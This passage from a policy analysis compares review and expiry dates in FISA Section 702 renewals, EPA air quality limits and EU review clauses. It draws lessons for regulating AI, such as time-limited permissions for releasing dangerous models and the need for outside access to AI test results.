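The 2024 act required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each FBI search for an American, the FBI to give a written reason for each search, and the Department of Justice to audit the searches. It also prohibited searches made solely to find evidence of ordinary crimes, except in response to threats to life. George Croner, a former National Security Agency lawyer, lists these and many other restrictions in *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law) and considers them the most extensive reforms in any renewal.

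These restrictions followed evidence that the FBI had repeatedly broken the earlier search rules, partly because supervisors did not check searches properly. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, a fall of 95%. The number rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025.

The act does not account for the whole fall because, as Croner acknowledges, some of its rules wrote into law what the FBI had already begun doing. The approaching expiry date may have encouraged those earlier changes, since the FBI had reason to improve its record before the vote, but the figures don't measure how much. They may also be incomplete. Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that the FBI had failed to track all of its searches and that the true number might be much higher. CyberScoop reported that critics considered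 it unclear how much difference the act had made.

The same renewal also expanded the law, which shows that a deadline can help a power's supporters as well as reformers who want to restrict it. Congress added drug trafficking to the subjects agencies could collect intelligence on, and widened the range of companies the government could compel to help. Croner defends the second change as an update to a definition based on "Internet architecture now almost 40 years old", a problem a surveillance court had pointed out, and stresses that it added no new targets. Goitein objects that it covers a "dizzying range" of companies and greatly extends the law's potential reach.

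The proposed warrant requirement failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie. Supporters expected another chance soon because the renewal lasted only two years. According to Croner, conservative Republicans accepted the bill only after the Speaker shortened the extension so that the next renewal would come under a presumed Trump presidency. Congress did not choose the interval to suit the evidence. An official report on the FBI's searches was not due until about 18 months after the act, which left legislators roughly six months to use it.

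### Why the power lapsed in 2026

Disagreements about surveillance were only part of the reason for the lapse. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte was Trump's pick for acting head of the intelligence services. Trump also complicated the negotiations by linking the extension to an election bill. EPIC, a privacy group, instead blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). None of these explanations involves a finding that the power had stopped being useful.

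The lapse had little immediate effect because Congress had provided that court approvals already in force would remain valid after the law expired. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time. It gave its latest approval in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, 278 days after the lapse.

After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. To get one, it would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. Applying for each one over a year would mean about 960 applications a day, so in practice most of the surveillance would have to end.

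This delay is a sensible precaution against losing an important intelligence source by accident. According to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme (Michigan Public, 2026). But it also moves the real deadline from June to the following March, and legislators who know this can let the official date pass.

By late November the old arguments over renewal had resumed. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes an effort by senior Democrats on the intelligence committees to renew the power before newly elected members took their seats. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to achieving them. On 18 November it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would include a renewal. More than 25 civil society groups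 opposed that route because it would avoid a proper debate.

### When a review date has an effect

The three systems depend on different people to make a date matter:

| | Air quality limits | EU review clauses | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assembles the evidence | EPA staff and an outside committee | Usually the Commission | Agencies, inspectors and a special court |
| What the public can see | Assessments, advice and reasons | Reports, once the Commission publishes them | Yearly statistics and some court opinions, often redacted |
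| Who can enforce the date | Citizens and states, in court | Mainly governments and EU institutions | Nobody needs to |
| What happens if nobody acts | The old limit stays | The old law stays | The power ends, after a delay |

An outside assessment seems to matter most after a review date has forced a decision. The EPA's advisory committee could not make the agency finish on time, but its advice gave judges and the public something to compare with the agency's decision. The Section 702 renewals suggest that it also helps when a law requires some of the evidence its next renewal will need. In 2024, Congress did this by ordering audits and yearly reports on the new search rules.

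If the old rule stays in force when a review is missed, someone outside the responsible body needs the power to enforce the deadline. The EPA's four scheduled reviews finished an average of 40 months late even though people could sue the agency, and the 1994 court order came only after the agency was years late. An organisation that nobody can sue probably wouldn't be more punctual.

An expiry date removes the need for a lawsuit, but it works best on a power that its holder wants to keep. The intelligence agencies had to accept limits to save Section 702. Developers would have no such incentive to save an expiring safety duty, so it would be better to put the expiry date on a permission. For example, a regulator could let a company release a dangerous model to selected users for a year, after which the company would have to present new evidence or withdraw the model. However, Congress has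 extended Section 702 for short periods, and regulators might similarly keep renewing such a permission to avoid a difficult decision.

The comparison with AI is weakest on speed. Even the EPA's shortened procedure took 33 months, from its announcement in June 2021 to the new limit in March 2024. If AI capabilities double every six months, they grow about 45-fold in that time. An old study of fine particles may still be sound, because the particles do not become more dangerous every year. But a test of an AI model may be of little use once a much better model has replaced it.

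Independent scientists also have easier access to evidence about air pollution than about advanced AI models. They can measure the air and compare it with hospital records without a factory's permission, but much of the evidence about AI models comes from tests inside the companies that make them. An outside committee could do little without a right to see the results. The EPA also cannot repeal its own review duty, because Congress wrote it, whereas a company can weaken its own, as Google DeepMind did in version 3.1 of its framework.

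The effect of the review dates in these laws is also hard to isolate, because nobody can observe the same laws without them. Even without review dates, the EPA might eventually have tightened its limits under public pressure, and Congress might have restricted the FBI after the reports of misuse. Prominent laws with determined opponents are also the most likely to attract lawsuits and close votes, so a review date in an obscure law that no campaign group is watching probably has much less effect.
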